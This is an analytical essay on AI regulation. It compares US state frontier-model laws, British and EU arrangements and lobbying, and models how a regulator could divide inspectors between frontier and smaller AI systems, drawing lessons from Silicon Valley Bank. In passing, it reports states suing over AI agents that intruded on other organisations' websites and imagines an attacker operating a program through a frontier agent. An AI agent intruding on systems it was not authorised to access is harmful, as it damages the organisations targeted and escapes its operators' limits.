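The US states of California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. The table draws on CSIS, Tam in *United States*, and CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; fullest duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | The most advanced models, from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
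| **Main duty** | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if a life is in imminent danger |
| **Outside audit** | Optional | Optional | Required every year |
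| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Date** | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 |

The laws are alike partly because the states copied one another. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026).

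Laws that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP cover very few companies. In May 2026, CSIS found only three such models in Epoch AI's estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number may be higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it.

California's penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, while the European maximum of 3 percent would be $600 million. The Californian law mainly gets information published, and it will do little to deter a company that is willing to pay.

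*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends this approach. Bailey argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to require disclosure while regulators don't yet know which precautions work, but a weaker reason to require only disclosure once a fault is familiar. Michigan's legislature, for example, did not need more transparency to know that a wage discrepancy does not prove fraud.

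### State laws on uses

Most state AI laws target neither large AI systems nor smaller ones that can cause serious harm. States enacted 276 AI laws from 2023 to 2025, but only 33 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI, according to an Institute for Family Studies survey cited in Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*. The others set up task forces, fund research or clarify older laws. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 further bills were under consideration in 2026.

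California, Connecticut, New York, Oregon and Washington regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. These laws generally require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to have safeguards for people at risk of harming themselves. Some are broad enough to cover a general assistant that remembers earlier conversations, so they could apply to products built on the largest models as well as those built on small models.

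Fewer states have broad rules on automated decisions. Colorado passed the best-known law in 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination in matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The legislature later postponed its start date from February to June 2026. Colorado has continued to legislate on AI since, and Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) lists it among the states with recent laws on subjects such as automated decision tools and chatbots. The 2024 text alone is therefore not a reliable guide to what companies in Colorado have to do now.

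Legal 500 reports that the office of New York's attorney general announced a new AI enforcement unit in November 2026 and is still hiring lawyers for it. The unit will enforce the RAISE Act and the state's updated law on companion chatbots from 1 January 2027, along with laws on data security and intimate images. Legal 500 believes it is the first state enforcement team in the country to work only on AI.

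### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government relies mostly on companies' cooperation. Its testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes the voluntary reviews under the executive order of June 2026 as the first federal review framework for frontier models. In September the heads of six companies signed a non-binding White House accord to monitor their models' capabilities and hire outside auditors.

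The government can be more forceful. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Such action is fast, but nobody outside the negotiations can check what the companies promised in return.

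The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would make some of this compulsory. Every frontier developer would have to publish reports on its new models. Large developers would also need an auditor to certify that they follow their own safety plans, and very large ones would need a licensed body to judge whether the plans are good enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. These requirements go further than any of the three state laws.

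President Trump has meanwhile tried to restrain the states through a December 2025 order, in which he set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing such laws anyway six months later.

### Powers and expertise in Britain

Britain has no general AI law. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, has described AI as "regulated at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". The Information Commissioner's Office deals with personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority with banks, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency with medical software. Their powers don't depend on the size of the AI system, so a hospital's sepsis alert falls under the same rules whether it runs on a regression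 or a frontier model.

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study frontier models. Its original remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The government also added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images, so the Institute still covers some harms to individuals. The US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, and CSIS treats both changes as signs that governments had stopped emphasising AI safety.

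As a result, the body that knows most about advanced models cannot require a developer to hand one over, and the bodies with legal powers have to find AI specialists elsewhere or borrow them. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that regulation by sector works well for some problems but wants to add safety requirements for the most powerful models, including compulsory tests before release. Ritchie argues that most frontier companies have already agreed to voluntary principles that could supply much of the content of these requirements.

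In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This regulator could combine the Institute's knowledge with powers over both models and uses. It would also have one budget, so its managers would have to decide openly how many people to assign to models and how many to uses. No one in the British government makes that decision now, because the Institute and the sector regulators have separate budgets.

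### Evidence and victims

The division may exist partly because legislators have different kinds of evidence about the two groups. They have case files on everyday systems, such as Michigan's, but mostly test results and forecasts about catastrophes that the largest models could cause.

This explains much of what the frontier laws require. A legislature that is unsure how large a danger is can reasonably start by making companies disclose what they know, and Ziosi defends SB 53 on this ground. But the evidence doesn't explain the order in which governments act. If they started where the case records are best, Europe would have begun with benefits and credit.

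Another explanation is that some victims, or the people who speak for them, can campaign more easily than others. Benefit claimants who don't know that a program scored them cannot easily find one another and campaign, while parents who have lost a child know about the harm and suspect a particular product. The companion-chatbot laws fit this explanation well. In September 2025 Megan Garcia and the father of Adam Raine told a US Senate committee about their sons' deaths, and California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots the following month.

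Researchers campaign on behalf of people who might die in a future catastrophe and cannot campaign for themselves. CSIS found that many of the same experts and civil-society groups worked on both the European code for general-purpose models and the American state bills, and that some of the groups shared philanthropic funders. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill on frontier models, and then chaired a working group on the European code.

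Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of human extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that public concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If public opinion alone had decided which laws passed, there would probably be more laws on automated hiring than on frontier models. A small group of well-organised experts seems to have influenced the frontier laws more than public opinion did.

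### Expertise and the number of organisations

An agency tends to look for the problems its staff know how to find, which helps explain why AISI and CAISI publish so much about cyberattacks. Testing a frontier model for hacking ability takes people who can build a simulated network, while auditing a benefits office takes people who know benefits law well enough to check a sample of decisions. But an agency's expertise partly results from earlier choices. Britain hired its testers because ministers were already worried about frontier models, and it could have hired auditors instead.

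The number of organisations involved better explains the timing. Rules on how AI is used burden governments as well as the many adopters that Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind. Before Europe's high-risk rules could work, standards bodies had to write technical standards and 27 governments had to set up authorities. The Commission needed only one office to enforce the rules on the largest models, because those rules cover only a few companies.

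Colorado's delay is consistent with this, since its law applied to employers, lenders and landlords as well as developers. The companion-chatbot laws, which involve relatively few companies, moved faster. The European ban on sexual images covers anyone who makes or uses such a system, but it requires no risk assessment or paperwork from companies that have nothing to do with such images. In these cases, governments postponed the rules that many organisations must prepare for.

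Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. He writes that regulating AI applications within a country is broadly feasible and already under way, while regulating the development of more capable systems around the world is much harder. But he is concerned with whether a government can control development at the global frontier. The American state laws attempt far less, since making a handful of companies publish a document is much easier than stopping a foreign laboratory from training a model.

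### Lobbying

Companies have lobbied against rules for both large and smaller AI systems. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a campaign to present regulation as an obstacle to progress. The institute thinks this campaign has reversed American policy and made European officials more reluctant to regulate.

The history of the state bills supports part of this account. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, hire independent auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after strong opposition from industry. The law he signed a year later has none of these requirements. New York's legislators also faced fierce opposition before they removed mandatory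 outside evaluations from the RAISE Act.

Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than those the bill covered. Yet SB 53, which he signed, also focuses on the largest models, and its main duties apply only to companies with high revenue. A draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision. Concern about small models therefore cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. SB 53's lighter burden on companies is a better explanation. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, also attributes the veto to worries that the bill was too broad.

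Lobbying is a better explanation for why the frontier laws are mild than for why they exist. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law are the ones with modest duties close to existing industry practice. Lobbying may also have affected which companies the laws cover. Anthropic published a model framework for legislators that "applies only to the largest AI systems and developers". A company may prefer a disclosure law it can easily obey to a stricter one, but a company that wanted only to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to propose exempting them.

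### The incidents of 2026

Recent incidents explain how vigorously governments have acted since the spring of 2026. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, the White House considered, for the first time under President Trump, requiring companies to submit models for review before release. The June order made the review voluntary, so the incident changed policy less than officials had first suggested.

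The attack on Hugging Face in July had a similar effect on enforcement. The Commission began discussing recalls, and in September New York's attorney general asked AI industry workers to report dangerous or illegal activity. According to Legal 500, a few states have sued or are considering lawsuits over agents that intruded on other organisations' websites. They have mostly relied on general consumer protection law, which applies whatever the size of the model.

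The incidents cannot explain why the frontier laws exist, because California and New York passed theirs in 2025 and the EU set the date of 2 August 2026 two years in advance. The Mythos announcement may have influenced Illinois, whose legislators approved SB 315 after it but before anyone knew of the Hugging Face attack. SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws that requires outside audits, which fits the idea that incidents lead to stricter laws, though one state is weak evidence.

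The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate how AI is used. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 surprised legislators, who were still negotiating the law, and they hurried to add rules for general-purpose models.

### Does attention to one group take from the other?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe often say that it distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks of AI worried them.

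In Hoes and Gilardi's study, people who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Every group was much more worried about the immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

The experiments were also large enough to detect small effects. If the participants were divided evenly among the three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group had 1,200 people. Comparing two groups of that size would usually reveal a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation, a common measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Reading such headlines is therefore unlikely to have a large distraction effect. But the participants read only a few headlines once, and years of news coverage may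 have a different effect.

Public concern also differs from staff or legislative time because a person can worry about two things at once, while time an agency or legislature spends on one issue is unavailable for another. According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is reasonable advice for a debate, but a government still has to decide how to divide a fixed budget.

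Legislatures have passed laws on both large AI systems and smaller ones. California's governor signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025 and the companion-chatbot law two weeks later. Connecticut has rules on companion chatbots and a narrow frontier law, which Tam says concentrates on whistleblowers and reporting risks within the company. Europe's high-risk rules are late because of delays in standards bodies and national capitals. These have their own staff, so the Brussels evaluators' work on frontier models did not cause the delays.

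The trade-off is clearer within a single agency. When the British institute stopped focusing on bias, its staff had more time for cyberattacks and less for discrimination, and no other body automatically took over the work. From January 2027, lawyers in New York's new unit will have to make the same kind of choice, such as whether to spend a month on a developer's safety framework or on a chatbot that encourages self-harm. They will probably decide based on complaints, so harms are likely to get more attention when the victims know what happened to them.

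Lawmakers could also give up rules on one group of systems to get rules on the other. The Fox News opinion column *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) proposes that the federal government regulate the most powerful systems while the states handle consumer protection, civil rights, and AI in schools, workplaces and public services. Each group of systems would then have its own regulator. But technology companies want federal law to replace some state rules. A trade association representative told Capitol News Illinois that conflicting state laws on chatbots and particular uses of AI would be costly for startups. If Congress overrode those laws in exchange for a national law on frontier models, people would gain protection from the largest models but lose some protection from smaller systems.

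The Great American AI Act, a draft from two members of the House of Representatives, would suspend certain state laws on the development of AI for three years but leave many state laws on its use in place, according to Mondaq. Howell (2026), at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot be expected to do it alone (*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*). Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but want Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with surveillance, data protection and competition. Such an agency could keep regulators from neglecting these broader problems while they focus on a few companies, provided Congress gave it enough staff for both.

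## How a regulator could allocate its attention

A regulator with a fixed staff prevents the most harm by sending each inspector where one more inspector makes the biggest difference, which is not always where total harm is greatest. Suppose benefit programs lead to false accusations against 2,000 people a year, and another inspector would prevent 10 of those accusations. If faulty hospital alerts harm only 1,000 patients a year but another inspector would protect 40 of them, the next inspector should go to the hospitals.

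Many regulators say they practise risk-based regulation. Baldwin and Black (2016), law professors at the London School of Economics, describe its core idea as concentrating on whatever most seriously threatens the regulator's objectives. This often leads to the same choice as sending inspectors where they would prevent the most harm. But a regulator following this approach would also assign many inspectors to a serious risk that they could barely reduce, and they would prevent little harm there.

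### Dividing 100 inspectors

A simple formula makes the rule precise. Suppose that a group of systems would harm H people a year if nobody inspected it, and that each inspector removes the same proportion of whatever harm is left. With x inspectors,

remaining harm = H × e^(−kx)

Here e is about 2.718, and k measures how effective an inspector is. Each additional inspector prevents roughly k times the remaining harm, so later inspectors prevent less than earlier ones. If k is 0.05, each prevents about 5 percent of what remains, and 14 inspectors halve the harm.

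Now let the regulator put x of its N inspectors on the largest systems (group 1) and the rest on smaller systems (group 2). The total remaining harm is

H₁e^(−k₁x) + H₂e^(−k₂(N − x))

This is lowest where its derivative with respect to x is zero, which gives

k₁ × H₁e^(−k₁x) = k₂ × H₂e^(−k₂(N − x))

In words, k times the remaining harm has to be equal in both groups. If it were higher for the largest systems, moving an inspector there would prevent more harm than it allowed elsewhere. Solving for x gives

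x = [ln(k₁H₁ ÷ k₂H₂) + k₂N] ÷ (k₁ + k₂)

A negative result means that every inspector should work on smaller systems.

In an invented example, a regulator has 100 inspectors. The largest systems carry a 0.1 percent chance each year of harming a million people, so H₁ is 1,000. Smaller systems harm 2,000 people a year. An inspector is more effective on the largest systems (k₁ = 0.05) than on smaller ones (k₂ = 0.01), because a handful of companies build the former and thousands of organisations use the latter. The best division is

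x = [ln(50 ÷ 20) + 1] ÷ 0.06 ≈ 32,

which leaves 68 inspectors for smaller systems.

If the regulator hired its inspectors one at a time, the first would prevent about 50 harms a year working on the largest systems but only 20 working on smaller ones. The first 18 would therefore all work on the largest systems, even though these cause half as much expected harm as the smaller ones. After that, about five of every six new inspectors would go to smaller systems. Once all 100 were in place, one more would prevent about ten harms a year in either group.

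The answer also depends on k. Inspectors of frontier models may achieve little if developers can refuse them access, as developers can in Britain. If k₁ were 0.01 as well, only 15 inspectors should work on the largest systems, and at 0.005 none should. In this example, a law that gave inspectors access and so raised k₁ from 0.01 to 0.05 would prevent about 500 more harms a year without any new staff.

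The formula assumes that even a single inspector is useful, but a team may need ten people before it can build a network for hacking tests. A regulator would then have to compare whole teams instead of adding inspectors one by one.

### A probability nobody can measure

The best way to divide 100 inspectors depends heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe. At 1 percent a year, about 70 should work on the largest systems and 30 on smaller ones. At 0.01 percent, all 100 should work on smaller systems.

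The regulator has to divide its staff without knowing which of these figures is right. The table gives the expected number of people harmed each year under four possible divisions.

| Inspectors on largest / smaller systems | If the true chance is 0.01% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 836 | 1,736 | 10,736 |
| 32 / 68 | 1,033 | 1,215 | 3,032 |
| 50 / 50 | 1,221 | 1,295 | 2,034 |
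| 70 / 30 | 1,485 | 1,512 | 1,784 |

Ignoring the largest systems works best if the danger from them is small, but very badly otherwise. An even split is never the best choice, but it leads to at most about 390 more harms than the best choice would. Each of the other three divisions can do worse than that. This is a reason to keep a substantial team on each group, though this reasoning depends on the range of probabilities the regulator takes seriously.

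Averaging gives a similar answer. If the regulator considers the three probabilities equally likely, their average is 0.37 percent, and about 54 inspectors should work on the largest systems. But the highest estimate accounts for nine-tenths of that average, so one pessimistic expert could change where much of the staff works. That is a good reason for the regulator to ask how the expert arrived at the estimate.

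### What expected harm leaves out

A regulator that thinks one irreversible disaster is worse than many smaller harms that add up to the same total could give the disaster extra weight. If each person harmed in a catastrophe counted three times, the best division in the original example would change from 32 and 68 to 50 and 50.

Fairness can instead be a reason to give smaller systems more attention. People whom a benefits office has already wronged have a claim on the government that people facing a possible future disaster don't have, particularly if the office is still using the same program. Giving harm from smaller systems double weight would leave only 20 inspectors on the largest ones. American oil and gas regulation provides a precedent for such adjustments. Koessler and colleagues cite its stricter limits on risk to vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.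 A regulator can't calculate whether two or three is the right weight, so elected politicians should choose it, or at least see what the regulator has chosen.

Inspections also produce information that can improve later decisions, even when they prevent no harm. Suppose again that the three probabilities are equally likely. If research could establish the true one before the regulator assigned its staff, the expected number of people harmed would fall by about 230 a year, as much as if the regulator hired 20 more inspectors. No real research programme could give such a definite answer. Still, the size of the possible gain is a reason for a regulator to spend some of its budget on measuring risks, including those it doesn't yet have good reason to rank highly.

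### Thresholds based on expected harm

Regulators in other industries often set a risk threshold, a limit on how much estimated risk they will accept. For each plant, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. If the catastrophe in the worked example killed a million people in a country of 70 million, a 0.1 percent yearly chance of it would expose each resident to a risk of one in 70,000, which is between the two nuclear limits. At a 1 percent chance, the risk would be one in 7,000, which the nuclear regulator would not accept, so the decision still depends on the same unmeasured probability as before.

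Koessler and colleagues still see uses for risk thresholds in AI. A common limit helps an organisation spend consistently on different dangers. It also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after discovering it. But a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low risk estimates.

For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk to accept, trace how a model could cause the harm in question, and work out which capability would make the risk too high. Testers would then look for that capability. Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it. They also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because this requires weighing harm against benefits and the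 cost of precautions.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposes using expected harm to compare AI companies' thresholds, which are hard to compare at present. OpenAI defines its threshold for cyber risk by what a model can do, Google DeepMind defines its threshold by how much extra harm a model could cause, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold.

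Anterola and colleagues would calculate the expected harm from each method of attack with and without AI, and attribute the difference to AI. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, that 10 percent succeed, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 12 percent, the expected harm rises to $144 million, and they would attribute the additional $44 million to AI. They would then adjust the result for how the developer releases the model, because restricting access to trusted customers reduces the harm and publishing the parameters can increase it.

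Anterola and colleagues say that the values they use are only illustrative. For cyber risk, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this cost by 1 percent could therefore add anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the example with 100 inspectors, an error of that size would change the allocation by nearly 40 people.

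For biological risk, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For models that automate AI research, they propose measuring the past trend in AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks it. They don't use expected harm for these models because they are not tied to one kind of damage. A regulator could borrow their method to keep its assumptions in one place, but it couldn't yet use the results to rank a protein model against a benefits program.

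### Sites that regulators rate low-risk

Environmental regulators have long had to decide how much attention to give thousands of minor sites. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) gives examples such as septic tanks, dry cleaners and small oil containers. Regulators usually give most of their attention to a few dangerous sites, although most of the sites they oversee are low-risk.

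Black and Baldwin argue that when a regulator rates a site "low risk", it means that the site is a low priority. The rating depends partly on the regulator's own situation. An agency may call only as many risks "high" as it has staff to handle, and departments may exaggerate their risks to get more resources. The rating also depends on how the agency groups risks. One farm that washes a little effluent into a river is a minor problem, so an agency that rates each farm separately will never give the practice a high rating, even though thousands of farms doing the same can ruin the river.

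They divide low risks by two questions. Would the risk be low without any precautions? And is it likely to change, or to add up across many sites, before the regulator next reviews it? Applied to AI, their four types might look like this:

| | Stable | May change or add up |
|---|---|---|
| **Low even without precautions** | A spam filter in one office | A cheap scoring tool that hundreds of landlords start to use |
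| **Low only because of precautions** | A program that suggests X-ray findings, which a doctor always checks | A chatbot whose developer could relax its safeguards in the next update |

A regulator can mostly leave a spam filter alone, but it needs a way to notice when a system in the right-hand column changes. Even environmental agencies found this difficult. Black and Baldwin surveyed officials at the four agencies that covered the United Kingdom and Ireland, and found that they generally regulated low-risk sites with the same methods as high-risk ones, but less often or less intensively. Many officials said that changes in risk were very hard to spot and that they often learned of them through complaints. Relying on complaints would often fail with benefit programs, as it did in Michigan.

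A regulator that pulls back from low-risk sites may also be neglecting a legal duty. In 2009 the European Court of Justice found that Ireland had broken its obligations under EU law on inspecting septic tanks, according to LSE's *Making waste treatment safer business*.

The comparison with septic tanks has limits. Black and Baldwin assume that low risks are relatively simple, well understood, reversible and uncontroversial. A small biological model has none of these properties, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as low-risk just because it is small. An AI system, unlike a septic tank, can also change overnight through a software update. In one respect, though, AI is easier to inspect. Each septic tank needs its own visit, but if 500 hospitals use the same alert, examining that one product can reveal a fault that affects all of them.

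### Silicon Valley Bank

Financial regulators also sorted organisations by size, with more expensive results. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, puts them in tiers by assets, except for eight globally important banks that face the strictest rules. Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology and life-science companies, was never in the strictest group. It grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of a review published in April 2023.

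Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, for a total of about 85 percent of its deposits. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March. To keep the panic from spreading, the federal government protected all the bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit. In the letter introducing its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that the failure had systemic consequences that its system of tiers had not allowed for.

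In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision tier from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank was growing fast. When the bank moved into the higher tier in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to 20. But the new team inherited a satisfactory rating, which made it reluctant to downgrade the bank quickly. The rules also gave the bank time to adjust, so its first official stress test, a check on whether it could survive a crisis, would have taken place in 2024, more than two years after it qualified for one.

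More inspectors alone did not solve the problem. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement to make the bank correct its weaknesses, but the bank failed before they delivered it. In the allocation formula, k was low because supervisors found faults but did not force the bank to fix them.

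The Federal Reserve blames the bank's managers first and doesn't claim that stricter rules would certainly have saved the bank. The law firm Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) describes a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general as more critical of supervisory staff. By Davis Polk's account, the inspector general blamed the tiers for weaker supervision only while the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve has since hired an outside firm, Starling, to examine the failures again (*Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites a report that Starling had asked for more time.

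Silicon Valley Bank's failure is a good reason to watch AI systems just below the top tier but a poor one to watch every small system, because the bank had over $200 billion in assets and was small only compared with the largest banks. The parallel with AI is also inexact. Depositors who saw one bank fail had reason to withdraw money from others, whereas a faulty benefits program doesn't make other programs fail unless they share a component. Supervisors could also follow the bank's growth in its accounts, while an AI developer can take a model from nothing to just below a compute threshold in one training run, or improve it greatly after training with little additional compute.

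### Basic duties and random checks

A regulator needs some information about smaller systems before it can apply any allocation rule to them. It could get this by imposing a few basic duties on every organisation that uses AI for decisions with serious consequences, and on every developer of a model with potentially dangerous abilities. Both groups would register their systems, name a responsible person, report serious incidents and give inspectors access. Organisations that make decisions about people would also report figures on decisions and appeals. Systems outside these groups, such as an office spam filter, would not need to be registered.

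Rules should be worded differently for the two groups. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles for frontier developers, such as a duty to develop models safely, while regulators supervise closely and build expertise. More specific rules would follow as safety practices mature. One reason is that these developers know more than the regulator about how to make their models safe, and can cope with some legal uncertainty. A small housing office has neither advantage, so it needs specific instructions, for example on how to notify claimants.

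Registration misses organisations that don't register or that describe their systems dishonestly, so inspectors should also check some systems at random. If organisations have registered 5,000 smaller systems and 20 inspectors each examine 20 a year, they would check 400 systems, or 8 percent. A particular faulty system would have only a 22 percent chance of being checked within three years, so nobody should rely on random checks to find it.

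The inspections are mainly useful for measuring the size of the problem. If 40 of the 400 inspected systems were seriously faulty, the regulator could estimate that about 10 percent of all 5,000 were, give or take three percentage points. Incident databases can't provide such a figure. The regulator could repeat the inspections every year to see whether its rules were working. It should not expect them to deter much, since Black and Baldwin cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference.

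The other inspectors assigned to smaller systems could investigate complaints, high rates of successful appeals, and products that many organisations use. If a random check found a fault in a widely used product, the regulator should go to the supplier before visiting more customers.

### Two teams and one incident channel

Overseeing the largest AI systems takes different skills from overseeing smaller ones, so a regulator would probably need a separate team for each. Each team should have its own annual budget. Otherwise, managers would be tempted to move everyone to frontier models after an incident such as the Hugging Face attack, and a benefits scandal the following year might lead them to move everyone back to smaller systems.

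With separate budgets, each team has a reason to exaggerate its own risks when the next budget is due, as Black and Baldwin found in other agencies. The regulator could make exaggeration harder by having people outside both teams estimate the harms, and by publishing the assumptions behind the estimates. It could also keep about ten of its 100 inspectors in reserve and reassign them every few months according to the latest evidence. In the worked example, a fixed even split is only about 7 percent worse than the best division when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, so the regulator wouldn't lose much by leaving the other 90 inspectors where they are.

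Both teams should receive incident reports through the same channel. Each report should include the name of the system and any AI model inside it, an estimate of how many people the problem has affected, and whether it is continuing. Suppose three housing offices report wrongly rejected applications, and each office bought a different product that uses the same compact model. If nobody recorded the model, the team for smaller systems might see unrelated mistakes. With that detail, the team can ask the developer for a correction and warn other users.

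A shared channel would also help when an attacker uses a frontier agent to operate a small scientific program. The frontier team could ask the company for its records of what the agent did, while specialists on the other team judged whether the program's output was dangerous. The regulator should appoint someone in advance to decide quickly which team is in charge.

### Moving a system up or down

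Silicon Valley Bank shows why a regulator should begin looking at a system before it reaches the next tier. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the regulator could ask for basic test results once a model's training compute reached 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also examine any model whose test scores had risen sharply since the last version, even if its training compute had barely changed. A system that moves up a tier should get a fresh assessment instead of keeping its old rating, and the most important safeguards should apply within weeks.

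The regulator should also consider other evidence. A dangerous result in a capability test, a serious incident, a rapid increase in users or the loss of whatever had kept a system's risk low could each raise that system's priority. For example, if a hospital stops having doctors check a program's suggestions, the regulator should treat the program as riskier even though its code hasn't changed.

Moving a system to lighter supervision should also require evidence. A frontier model might qualify after tests find no dangerous abilities, or once much more capable models have replaced it. A benefits program could qualify after a year in which sampled cases show no problems. An open-weight model is different because the developer can't promise that users will keep its safeguards in place. Once a dangerous ability is available in many such models, the regulator should assign the inspectors to work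 on defences against it rather than just remove the danger from its list.

Companies can manipulate any such rule. A developer might keep a system just below a threshold, or ask for it to be moved down soon after a favourable test. The regulator could reduce this by letting officials move a system up temporarily on reasonable suspicion, with a deadline for confirming or reversing the decision.

### How the EU can designate a smaller model

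The EU already has a procedure for moving a general-purpose model into a stricter regulatory tier. The European Commission can treat a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most capable models. According to the Commission, it can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it. The panel matters because outside experts may notice a dangerous model before officials do.

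Annex XIII of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider a model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, its training compute (or the estimated cost, time or energy use of training), and its types of input and output, according to Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The Commission must also consider the model's tested abilities, and it has said that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The remaining criteria concern how widely people use the model. The Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, and it also considers the number of registered individual users.

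A regulator would weigh these criteria together instead of computing a score from them, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. Having 10,000 business users would therefore not by itself settle whether a model poses systemic risk. This procedure suits a model such as Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 although its estimated compute was below the threshold.

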